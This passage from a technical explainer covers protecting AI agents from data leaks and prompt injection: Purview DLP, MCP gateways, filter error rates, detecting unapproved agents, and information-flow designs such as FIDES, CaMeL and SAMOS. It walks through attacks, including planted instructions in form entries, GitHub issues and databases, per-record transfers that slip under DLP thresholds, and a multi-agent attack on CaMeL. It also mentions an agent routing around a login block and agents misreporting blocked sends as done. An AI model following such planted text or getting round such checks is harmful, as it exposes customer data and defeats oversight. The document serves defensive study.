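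The AI application handles all five checkpoints, so a check built into it could cover the whole request. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP by the component that should stop them, and describes the application as the last programmable control point before a tool runs. It also finds that existing defences concentrate on the tools and leave the application comparatively unprotected. But a company whose staff use six AI applications would need the check in all six, and it still wouldn't cover requests that a thief makes with a stolen token outside those applications.

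### What Purview covers

In May 2026, Microsoft made Purview's protections generally available for Agent 365, its system for registering and managing a company's agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, DLP rules can block or audit exchanges between agents and people in Teams, in OneDrive or SharePoint, and by email. The documentation lists tool calls under auditing but not under DLP. In the printing example, Purview should therefore be able to block the email if it goes through the company's Microsoft mail system, but it would only record the CRM query.

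However, Microsoft writes in its account of the poisoned supplier-checking tool that Purview's DLP policies inspect the parameters of tool calls and can block sensitive data in them. The agent in that scenario was built in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* explains that coverage varies by agent type, so both statements may be correct. A company can test its coverage by sending an invented customer record through each of its agents' tools and checking whether Purview blocks it.

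| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| DLP for exchanges between Agent 365 agents and people | Available since May 2026 |
| Audit log of Agent 365 tool calls | Available |
| DLP checks that developers add to their own AI applications | Available since July 2026 |
| DLP for prompts to Copilot Studio agents | Public preview |
| DLP for prompts to agents built in Foundry | Preview from May 2026, with general release scheduled for October |
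| DLP for agents that run on staff computers | Announced in November 2026 |

The date for developers' own applications comes from Mhungu (2026), in *Data Security & AI Report*. A company that writes its own agents could presumably use those checks at any of the five points. The controls for Copilot Studio and for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, cover less. Microsoft says the Copilot Studio control blocks sensitive data in a prompt before the agent runs. It would catch a card number that the salesperson pastes in, but not the 400 records her agent fetches afterwards. Microsoft announced the Foundry version in May (Microsoft, 2026) and has since postponed its general release from June to October (Microsoft, 2026).

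Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, expects most of what Microsoft announced at its November conference to enter public preview in January 2027. He warns that until then, Purview doesn't scan files people upload or link to in a Copilot prompt.

Administrators also have to add each new Agent 365 agent to Purview's DLP rules, as they would a new employee, although Purview audits the agent automatically. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* suggests applying the rule to a group of agents, so that administrators can add a new agent to the group without editing the rule.

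When Purview blocks something, the agent receives no notice. The salesperson's agent might report that it had sent the list while the printers were still waiting for it. Microsoft therefore tells companies to alert the agent's owner, who has to work out what the block interrupted.

### What a gateway adds

To use a gateway, a company gives the agent the gateway's address instead of the CRM's. The gateway receives each `tools/call` request, checks the tool and its arguments, and passes the request to the CRM's MCP server. It then checks the result before returning it to the agent. A gateway can therefore inspect the three middle checkpoints, but normally not the prompt or the final answer, which pass between the application and the model. For example, it can detect that the agent is emailing 400 records, but not whether the salesperson asked for that.

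If one gateway handles all of an agent's tools, it can also catch leaks between them. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes "context bleed", in which data from one server stays in the model's context and accidentally ends up in a request to another. For example, the salesperson's agent might send a customer's whole record to an outside address-checking service that needs only the postcode. A gateway that has just passed on that record from the CRM can recognise it in the next call.

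A gateway can return an error when it blocks a call, so the agent doesn't assume the call succeeded. But the agent may then look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when it ran into a login problem. So the gateway has to be the only route to the CRM, and the CRM should refuse the agent's token when it comes from anywhere else.

A gateway is also a valuable target because it needs a separate token for every service behind it. An attacker who broke in could steal all of them at once, as the attackers did at Drift.

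### Four ways to send the same customers

The next table shows how the usual detection methods would handle four transfers of the 400 Scottish customers' data. The entries are predictions based on how each method works, not test results.

| | The exact list, to a stranger | A summary, to a stranger | One customer per call, to a stranger | The exact list, to the printers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, such as email addresses | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | False alarm |
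| Exact matching against CRM records | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it | False alarm |
| Document fingerprints | Catches it if the company has indexed that list | Misses it | Usually misses it | False alarm if the company has indexed that list |
| Trained classifier | Probably catches it | May catch it | Probably misses it | Probably a false alarm |
| Sensitivity labels | Usually misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually no alarm |

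Most methods can recognise the exact list. Fingerprints are less useful for lists than for documents, because an agent can produce a new list with every query and nobody can index them all in advance. Labels work badly because people attach them to files, and a database query result isn't a file.

The summary might read, "Three Scottish hospital groups have contracts ending in March, and they pay a fifth less than list price." A competitor could make good use of that sentence, but it contains no name, number or address for a check to match. Summarising is one of the main uses of agents, so this gap matters more than it did with pasted text. Labels on the source files wouldn't help either, because new content from an Agent 365 agent doesn't inherit them, according to Microsoft's documentation.

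An agent can get past data loss prevention (DLP) rules by sending one customer's record at a time, because the rules often have a threshold, such as ten records in one message. Without a threshold, a rule would stop an agent from writing to a customer about her own order. An agent can make 400 small calls in minutes, so the software has to count records across calls. It should count only records sent to someone other than the customer they describe, so that it doesn't flag an agent that writes to 400 customers about their own contracts.

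The transfer to the printing firm contains the same data as the first one, so a detector that looks only at content must block both or allow both, however accurate it is. The company can distinguish them by destination, with a rule that allows customer lists to go to the printing firm.

Checking only the destination can still miss a leak. In Microsoft's scenario, the invoices went to a server that the finance team had approved. The printing firm needs names and postal addresses, but it doesn't need contract values, or any data in a month without a mailing. A better rule would let the agent send names and postal addresses to the firm for a mailing that the sales manager has scheduled. The software should look up that mailing in the company's own records, because a hijacked agent can give a false purpose.

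### A 1% error rate

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter then raises about 100 false alarms a day. If five of the calls leak data and the filter catches 90% of leaks, it also raises an average of 4.5 real alarms. Only about 4% of the alarms are real, and reviewing all of them at five minutes each takes nearly nine hours a day.

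If the filter blocks calls automatically, its mistakes interrupt the agents' work. If it wrongly blocks 1% of calls, a task with 30 calls has a 26% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.99³⁰), assuming the errors are independent. In practice, many of the errors will be repeats. A filter that flags the printers' list in March will probably flag it again in April, and a single exception prevents that.

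Checking fewer calls can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 calls send anything outside the company, and all five leaks are among them. Applying the same filter only to those calls would raise about five false alarms and 4.5 real ones. Someone who knows that nearly half the alarms are real is much more likely to read them.

Published accuracy figures can be misleading. Acharya and Gupta report 89.63% accuracy for MCP-Guard, a filter that looks for attacks in MCP traffic using static checks, then a neural network, and then a language model that makes the final judgement. Accuracy is the share of test cases that a filter classifies correctly, so it depends on how many of those cases are attacks. A filter that allowed every call would be 99.95% accurate on the company's traffic but would catch nothing. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the errors are false alarms.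 If MCP-Guard made errors on 10.37% of harmless calls, the company would have over 1,000 false alarms a day.

A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, both measured on traffic similar to the buyer's. The range of threats covered also matters. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 defences and found that none covered more than 34% of the threats on their list. They give a theoretical figure of 91% for their own combined design.

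The delay per check matters too, because agents make many calls. If a check takes 0.2 seconds and the gateway inspects both the arguments and the result, a task with 30 calls takes 12 seconds longer. A language model that needs two seconds for each check would add two minutes. This is a good reason to run fast checks first and use the language model only for doubtful cases.

Error rates can also change after the company buys the product. Hoitingh notes that Microsoft is changing Purview's built-in detectors, which will change what existing rules match, and advises companies to test for unexpected blocks and gaps. A company could keep a few hundred typical tool calls, some with invented customer data, and rerun them after each update.

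### Calls that bypass the checks

An MCP server can run on an employee's own computer. The AI application starts it like any other program and exchanges messages with it directly, so a gateway elsewhere on the network can't inspect those messages. Nightfall, which sells an MCP gateway, acknowledges this limit. Such servers are common among programmers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

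Software on the laptop can fill part of this gap. Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) describes how Microsoft's security software lists coding agents such as Claude Code, and their MCP servers, on staff PCs and Macs. The list shows which connections exist, but not what data they carry.

Traffic between cloud services doesn't pass through the laptop. The company can use a gateway for this traffic only if the agent's provider lets it choose where tool calls go. Otherwise, the company relies on what the agent's provider and the CRM's provider check and record.

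Microsoft is trying to collect those records in one place. Microsoft (2026) says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, and that the service can now bring in agents from platforms such as Salesforce and Amazon Bedrock. On supported platforms, administrators can see what someone asked an agent to do and which tools it called. This helps them investigate a transfer but doesn't stop it. Purview's coverage of outside agents has also lagged behind its coverage of Microsoft's own. In an earlier announcement, Microsoft included other companies' agents in its inventory but assigned risk levels only to agents built on its own platforms.

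### Finding agents that nobody approved

A company can't route an agent through a gateway if it doesn't know the agent exists. An employee can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of Python, and the script has no installer or product name for an inventory to detect.

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested whether software can detect such agents. They wrote Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans a Windows computer every hour. It looks for a process connected to a known AI provider that also runs commands on the computer, and it checks installed programs and configuration files.

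Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent. A script that runs commands and connects to a language model behaves just like one that runs commands and connects to a software download site. Canale and Soulis call such a pair "behavioural twins". A detector that ignores what is at the other end of the connection can't tell them apart, just as a content detector can't tell the stranger from the printers.

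The tests ran five times on one laptop, using programs built for the study. Twelve were synthetic agents, most of which contacted real AI providers with invalid keys. The other nine were harmless programs, three of them twins of the agents. The table counts a program as flagged if the method flagged it in most of the five runs.

| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
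| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Any script that has a secure web connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program that has a secure web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates how well Agent Detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the program after seeing its errors on some of the same tests, and they scanned within seconds of starting each agent. When they ran it with administrator rights, which is closer to how a company would run it, the program found 11 of the 12.

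Agent Detector did less well in two further experiments. When an agent contacted its provider only every ten seconds and closed the connection in between, Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans. If such an agent worked all day, eight scans, one at a random moment in each hour, would still have a 98% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.625⁸). The scans would usually miss an agent that works for ten minutes a day.

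The other experiment involved providers that share network addresses with unrelated services. Agent Detector identifies these providers from the computer's temporary record of recently visited domain names, whose entries lasted at most five minutes. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. The program also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, and one inside WSL 2, which runs Linux within Windows.

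When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice she must acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking pushes staff towards personal devices, which the company can't monitor. That fits experience with chat assistants, though their study didn't test how employees respond to the notice.

### What the logs contain

A company that logs every prompt, tool call and result can reconstruct a leak afterwards, but the log becomes a second store of sensitive data. The log of the printing request would contain another copy of the 400 customer records. If a customer later asks the company to delete her data, it has to delete it from the log too. A thief who gets into the log may also find passwords, as the Drift thieves did in support cases.

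The employees also lose privacy. Microsoft stores their prompts to supported AI applications, and the responses, in their mailboxes, where investigators can search them. It also captures them in an audit log. Someone who asks an assistant how to word a request for sick leave may not expect investigators to be able to find the conversation. Some of Purview's monitoring tools give users some protection by replacing their names with pseudonyms, but an investigator who has a reason can look up the names.

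Canale and Soulis point out that an hourly record of active agents shows when each employee works with one, even if the record contains no content. They designed Agent Detector to record that a secret key exists but not the key itself, and never to read prompts or files. In their reading of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that scans every laptop hourly should expect to carry out a formal assessment of the risks to staff. French employers must also tell employees beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must consult the works council.

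A company can log less and still investigate most incidents. For each call, it could keep the time, the tool, the destination, the fields and the CRM's internal number for each record, and save the full content only when the filter raises an alarm. In the example with 10,000 calls a day, it would save the full content of about 104. The company needs the record numbers to know which customers to warn after a leak. But if the filter misses a summary like the one about the hospital groups, the company won't have a copy of what the agent sent.

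## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A content check misses the summary about the three Scottish hospital groups because the sentence contains no name or number to match. Information flow control can stop it because it relies on where the sentence came from, not how it is worded. The software labels data when the agent reads it, gives the same labels to anything the model makes from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. The check is ordinary code outside the model, so a hijacked model can request a forbidden transfer but can't complete it. Dorothy Denning published the mathematics behind this method in 1976.

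### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Researchers at Microsoft adapted the method to agents in a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The other marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

When a model produces something from several inputs, the result inherits the least trusted and most secret of their labels. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

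ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ℓ means "the label of" and ⊔, called the join, combines two labels into the stricter result. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, and public joined with secret gives secret. For lists of readers, the join keeps only the names on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

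The rule is cautious because it is hard to tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output. It also prevents an attacker from making a text trusted by getting a model to rewrite it. *SPA* (2026), which keeps labels across a user's successive requests, gives the example of an untrusted email whose summary is also untrusted.

Costa and colleagues check tool calls against two basic policies:

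- **Trusted action:** the agent may make a call only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to make it.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies the first policy to calls that change something. A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of the two policies, so a user can deliberately share a secret, but an injected instruction can't make the agent share one.

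### A customer record, a form entry and an email

Suppose a salesperson's agent can read Acme's contract record and a stranger's entry in a web form. The record is trusted, and only sales staff may read it. The form entry is untrusted, and both the sales staff and the stranger may read it. Once the model has read both, everything it writes is untrusted, and only sales staff may read it.

The entry contains an instruction to email Acme's terms to the stranger, and the model follows it. The table shows how Kolluri and colleagues' policies apply to the resulting email call and four other calls.

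| What the agent has read | What it tries to do | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's record | Send the terms to Acme's buyer, as the salesperson asked | Passes | Fails | Allowed |
| Both | Send Acme's terms to the stranger | Fails | Fails | Refused |
| Both | Send a summary to the sales manager | Fails | Passes | Allowed |
| Both | Change Acme's phone number | Fails | Not relevant | Refused |
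| Both | Thank the stranger for his enquiry | Fails | Fails | Refused |

The last refusal is a false alarm. The thank-you message contains nothing about Acme, but the model wrote it with Acme's record in its context, so the message inherits that record's secrecy.

The labels have to apply to individual fields, because one CRM record can contain both a contract value that staff entered and a comment that a stranger typed. If the company marks the whole record as trusted, any instructions in the comment pass the first policy. If it marks the whole record as untrusted, the agent can change very little after reading it.

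### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

An agent can avoid many false alarms if the model that chooses its actions never reads untrusted text. Willison proposed such a design in 2023. A privileged model with tools reads only the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model can use by name without seeing its contents.

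This protects the choice of steps but not the data they use. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how Google DeepMind researchers exposed this gap. If a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes, anyone who can plant text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address.

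Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by also tracking the data. Suppose the salesperson says, "Send our price list to the person who made the latest enquiry."

1. The planning model reads her request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. With invented function names, it might look like this:

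```
enquiry = get_latest_enquiry()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the sender's email address", enquiry)
prices = get_file("price-list.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=prices)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It stores the form entry in `enquiry`, and the planning model never sees it.
3. The quarantined model reads the entry and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
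4. The interpreter records that `address` came from `enquiry`, so the address is untrusted.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If anyone may read the price list, the email goes out. If only staff may read it, the interpreter asks the salesperson or refuses.

If the stranger also asks for the customer table in the form entry, nothing happens, because no line in the program fetches it. The stranger could still get the quarantined model to return someone else's address, so the last step is necessary.

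The design also reduces the data a model provider receives. The planning model needs to be capable, but it gets only the user's request. The quarantined model can be smaller. Willison notes that it could run on the user's own computer, and then customer records would not have to go to an outside provider.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel booking. To test a defence, researchers plant instructions in the emails, files or web pages that the agent will read. They measure how often the attack succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

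CaMeL is very secure on this test, but it can make an agent much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code against 629 attacks. None succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, so 29 is probably a low estimate.

CaMeL also costs more to run. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it.

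Newer models work better under CaMeL's restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
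| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test alone doesn't show that the protection is worth this loss. However, the attacks came from a public benchmark, and nobody adapted them to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large exercise in which testers did adapt their attacks, and some succeeded against every frontier model tested. For the strongest models, CaMeL's main benefit is therefore protection against attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

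### When one protected agent instructs another

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in that study all exploited messages between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three agents that run on GPT-5.2 and each use CaMeL. One coordinates the work, another queries a database, and the third sends notifications. The user asks them to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

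The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treat the planted text as data. The coordinator then puts the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model follows the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, the weakness demonstrated with these three agents affects any hierarchy of such agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. A company that splits its sales agent into three can't rely on protecting each one separately.

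Their solution divides each message between agents into two parts: instructions, which the receiving planning model reads, and data, which it can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter prevents tool results from entering the instructions part. With this change, no attack succeeded, and the completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

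### How FIDES plans step by step

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before it receives any results. The program can include branches for cases such as a customer having no email address, but the model has to write them in advance. FIDES lets the main model choose one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent.

When part of a tool's result is less trusted than the current context, FIDES hides that part in a variable and leaves the rest visible. The main model can then query a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer. For example, it can check whether an email contains a meeting request and allow only yes or no. That answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it. The main model can also read the whole variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and FIDES will block some later tool calls.

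Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a simpler agent that has the same labels and policies but doesn't hide anything. The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

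Hiding untrusted text helped in every setting except travel, where the policies already permitted most calls and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES' travel score to 68%.

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent. Against FIDES, they succeeded 21 times with its policy checks switched off and never with them on, after the researchers had excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. Hiding the text therefore prevented most of the attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest.

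*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the CaMeL and FIDES designs to agents that operate a whole computer through its screen. Token costs rose to 1.88 times the normal level with CaMeL and 29.6 times with FIDES.

### SAMOS labels tools instead of data

CaMeL and FIDES both require changes to the agent and someone to label the data. SAMOS, developed at Brown University, avoids most of this by labelling tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) gives each MCP tool a high or low label for the secrecy of what it reads and another for the secrecy of the places it writes to. A gateway keeps a label for the whole session and blocks calls that conflict with it.

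Ntousakis tested SAMOS on the GitHub demonstration, in which a stranger's public issue made an agent publish private data. When the agent reads the public issue, the gateway marks the session as low and then refuses to let the agent open a private repository. The usual rule would let the agent read the private file and refuse only the later attempt to publish it. SAMOS keeps private data out of the hijacked model's context, but it also stops a developer from having her agent compare a public bug report with private code. Ntousakis suggests handling such work in separate sessions with different agents.

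| | CaMeL | FIDES | SAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has labels | Each value in the program | Each field the agent reads | Each tool and the session |
| What the labels record | Source and permitted readers | Trustworthiness and permitted readers | Secrecy, as high or low |
| Where the check runs | In a special interpreter | In the agent's software | In an MCP gateway |
| Tests | AgentDojo | AgentDojo | One GitHub attack |

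Labelling tools is much less work than labelling every record, but one tool often handles both public and private data. GitHub's file reader opens both kinds of file, so its maker would have to split it into two tools or have it report whether each file is private.

SAMOS also has no label for trustworthiness. In a CRM, a stranger's form entry sits among confidential records, so the tool that reads them has a high secrecy label. SAMOS could still stop the agent from emailing the data to an outsider, but it would not stop a planted instruction to overwrite every customer's phone number, because the secrecy labels permit moving data between two places with high labels.

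### Microsoft's experimental releases

Developers can already build agents with FIDES, which Microsoft added to its Agent Framework toolkit as an experimental feature in May, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to send labels through MCP. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an optional setting in GitHub's MCP server that marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has experimental support for these labels. It enforces policies for only some of the GitHub server's tools, and not yet for other MCP servers. The labels aren't part of the MCP standard, though Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal.

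Microsoft's example of an office assistant involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco isn't entitled to see the figures yet, but he has emailed Alex to ask about them. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the agent could send the reply.

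### What the guarantees cover

If the labels are correct and the policies match what the company wants, untrusted text can't cause a call that the policies forbid, however the attacker words it. This is a stronger assurance than a filter that catches 99% of attacks provides, but it leaves several gaps.

Labels can be wrong. A developer may paste a stranger's bug report into a private repository, where GitHub's scheme would mark it as trusted. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though someone may have shared it more widely. Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer connects a CRM and forgets the labels, the software will let customer records go anywhere. Microsoft is asking users whether the default should be stricter.

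The guarantees also hold only if the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues exclude attacks through poisoned tool descriptions, such as the adding tool that redirected a user's email. They also exclude the model's own mistakes. If an agent with no outside text in its context deleted the wrong database while following a trusted request, the deletion would pass the trusted-action check.

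An allowed message can contain harmful text. In the earlier example, the software let the agent send a summary to the sales manager, although a stranger's form entry had influenced it. That summary could contain false figures or a link to a phishing site. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) also lists harmful text in permitted output among the limits of such defences. A company can require every part of a message to be trusted, but then its agent can't pass on summaries of outside email.

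FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, but answers need checking too, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in one. Microsoft's remedy is to treat links to unapproved sites as public outlets.

Data can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent opens one public web page if a customer's contract is worth more than £500,000 and another if it isn't. Neither address contains the value, but whoever runs the site learns whether it is above £500,000. Twenty such choices, each halving the remaining range, would reveal any value up to about £1 million to the nearest pound. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read something secret.

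*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested FIDES on 40 scenarios in which data influenced an agent's choices indirectly. FIDES missed 23 of them. It also flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which the data had no effect on what the agent sent or did.

### When the rules are too strict

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in text it can't trust, such as paying a bill according to the details in a file. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks, and over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Strict policies block many of these tasks even when there is no attack, because the software can't distinguish a real bill from a planted one. A person then has to approve the tool call, or the task fails.

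Labels can still reduce the number of approvals. Many agents ask for approval before every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs it only when a call fails its policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed using OpenAI's o3-mini. PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES, shows the main model the labels and policies that apply, so that the model can account for them when planning.

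| | Approvals | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once, and the agent does all ten without asking again. This saves nine interruptions, but the user has to notice any planted instruction before approving the email. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop malicious actions, which is optimistic given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

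Somebody also has to write the policies. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES depend on tools with clear meanings. A company can write a sensible rule for "send email" but not for "click at this point on the screen". Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about such rules. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe to do so.

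Microsoft suggests using MCP's tool labels when a company doesn't want to write a policy for every tool. A tool's maker can label it as read-only, as destructive, or as dealing with the outside world. The agent's software could always allow read-only tools that stay inside the company, let read-only tools that contact outsiders receive only public data, and ask a person before any destructive call. This would cover many tools with little work, but it relies on each maker to label its own tools correctly.
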